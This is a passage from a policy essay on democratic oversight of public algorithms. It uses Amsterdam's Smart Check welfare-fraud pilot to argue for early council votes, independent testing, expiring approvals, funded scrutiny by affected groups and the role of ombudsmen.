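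The Participation Council took part in order to object, but its opposition has similarly come to serve as evidence that the city listens. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents Smart Check as an example of involving citizens. The guidelines credit the committee with "valuable input" and mention that the algorithm was "eventually discontinued", but not that the committee had asked the city to discontinue it. The city had already described its work with the committee in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), published eight months after the alderman ended the pilot.

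Publication also does little if nobody can use what the agency publishes. The research that de Troya and colleagues review found that algorithm registers tend to be either too sparse to be useful or too technical for most citizens. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors could not tell who the city's register was for. The same research found a modest benefit inside government, because filling in a register makes organisations take stock of their algorithms and risks.

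Still, a council can reject the whole system of scoring welfare applicants, while a caseworker can only object to one score at a time. Whether a council ever does so depends on how the law sets up the vote.

### Making refusal a real possibility

The body that reviews the algorithm must be able to refuse it and must hear about it early. Amsterdam's city councillors learned of Smart Check after years of work, when refusing would have meant writing off most of the cost. If they had voted earlier on whether to build a fraud score at all, a refusal would have wasted less money. Green also suggests involving the public at that stage, when an agency is still deciding which uses of algorithms are worth exploring.

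Those who vote also need evidence that the agency did not select. Lighthouse Reports found a workable way to get it in Amsterdam. European privacy law barred the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The tests showed that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked. The method requires some trust, because officials could in principle return false numbers, and Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. A council could make such access a condition of approval.

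Expert panels can also give independent advice. Since 2022, Rotterdam has had a council of academic experts on algorithms in cities, the Algoritmeadviesraad. Experts can spot a badly chosen cut-off, but they have no special authority on whether a city should profile people who apply for welfare.

People who will be affected by an algorithm need money to examine the evidence themselves. With the €35,000 it paid Deloitte, Amsterdam could have hired a statistician for the Participation Council. The statistician might have asked in 2021 why over half the training cases were suspicious when the city normally flagged 7 per cent. Funding would not have changed the members' main objection, about rights and proportionality, but it would have let them challenge the city on accuracy too.

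Approval should also expire. A council could approve a three-month pilot, after which the agency would have to switch the algorithm off unless councillors voted again after seeing the results. In Amsterdam, that second vote would have taken place after the bias reappeared. Instead, stopping the pilot depended on an alderman who was willing to do it. Expiry dates can also become a formality if councils renew everything in a single vote. It would help if the first approval stated which results would end the project, such as the algorithm flagging more people than the caseworkers did.

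### Majorities and empty meetings

Democratic approval may not protect the people most at risk. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare at the end of 2024. Everyone else could benefit from the projected savings with no risk of a home investigation prompted by Smart Check, so a council that faithfully represented most voters might approve the system even if it led to false accusations against a few people.

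Part of Green's answer is the first stage, where red lines rule out some uses before anyone votes. Courts can also strike down discriminatory systems that a majority supports. For the remaining uses, the law could require the agency to report errors separately for each affected group, and require the council to answer each group's objections in writing before it votes. Amsterdam now reserves at least six of up to twelve seats on its welfare advisory council for clients or their representatives, under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), though their role is still only to advise.

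These safeguards are imperfect, but without a public vote, officials who answer to the same majority usually decide in private. Minorities may do better when they can see a proposal and organise against it. Green points out that local campaigns won American bans on police facial recognition and predictive policing despite strong resistance from agencies.

The other difficulty is that few people will read a technical report or attend a meeting about one. Openresearch.amsterdam acknowledges that many citizens find AI unapproachable. It notes that surveys reach many people but often give them little influence, while a panel lets a small group learn enough to argue with the developers.

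Low attendance matters less if the few who take part can represent others and understand the evidence. One good objection can be enough, since a judge reviewing a notice-and-comment decision considers whether the agency answered the arguments, not how many people made them. De Troya and colleagues recommend giving more attention to ombudsmen and civil society groups, which already help people in disputes with the state. Dutch municipal ombudsmen report to the city council, and the municipality must cooperate with their investigations. An ombudsman who has handled 50 complaints about halted benefits may have a better idea of what a new fraud score would do than anyone could get from a survey, and she can demand the files to check whether she is right.
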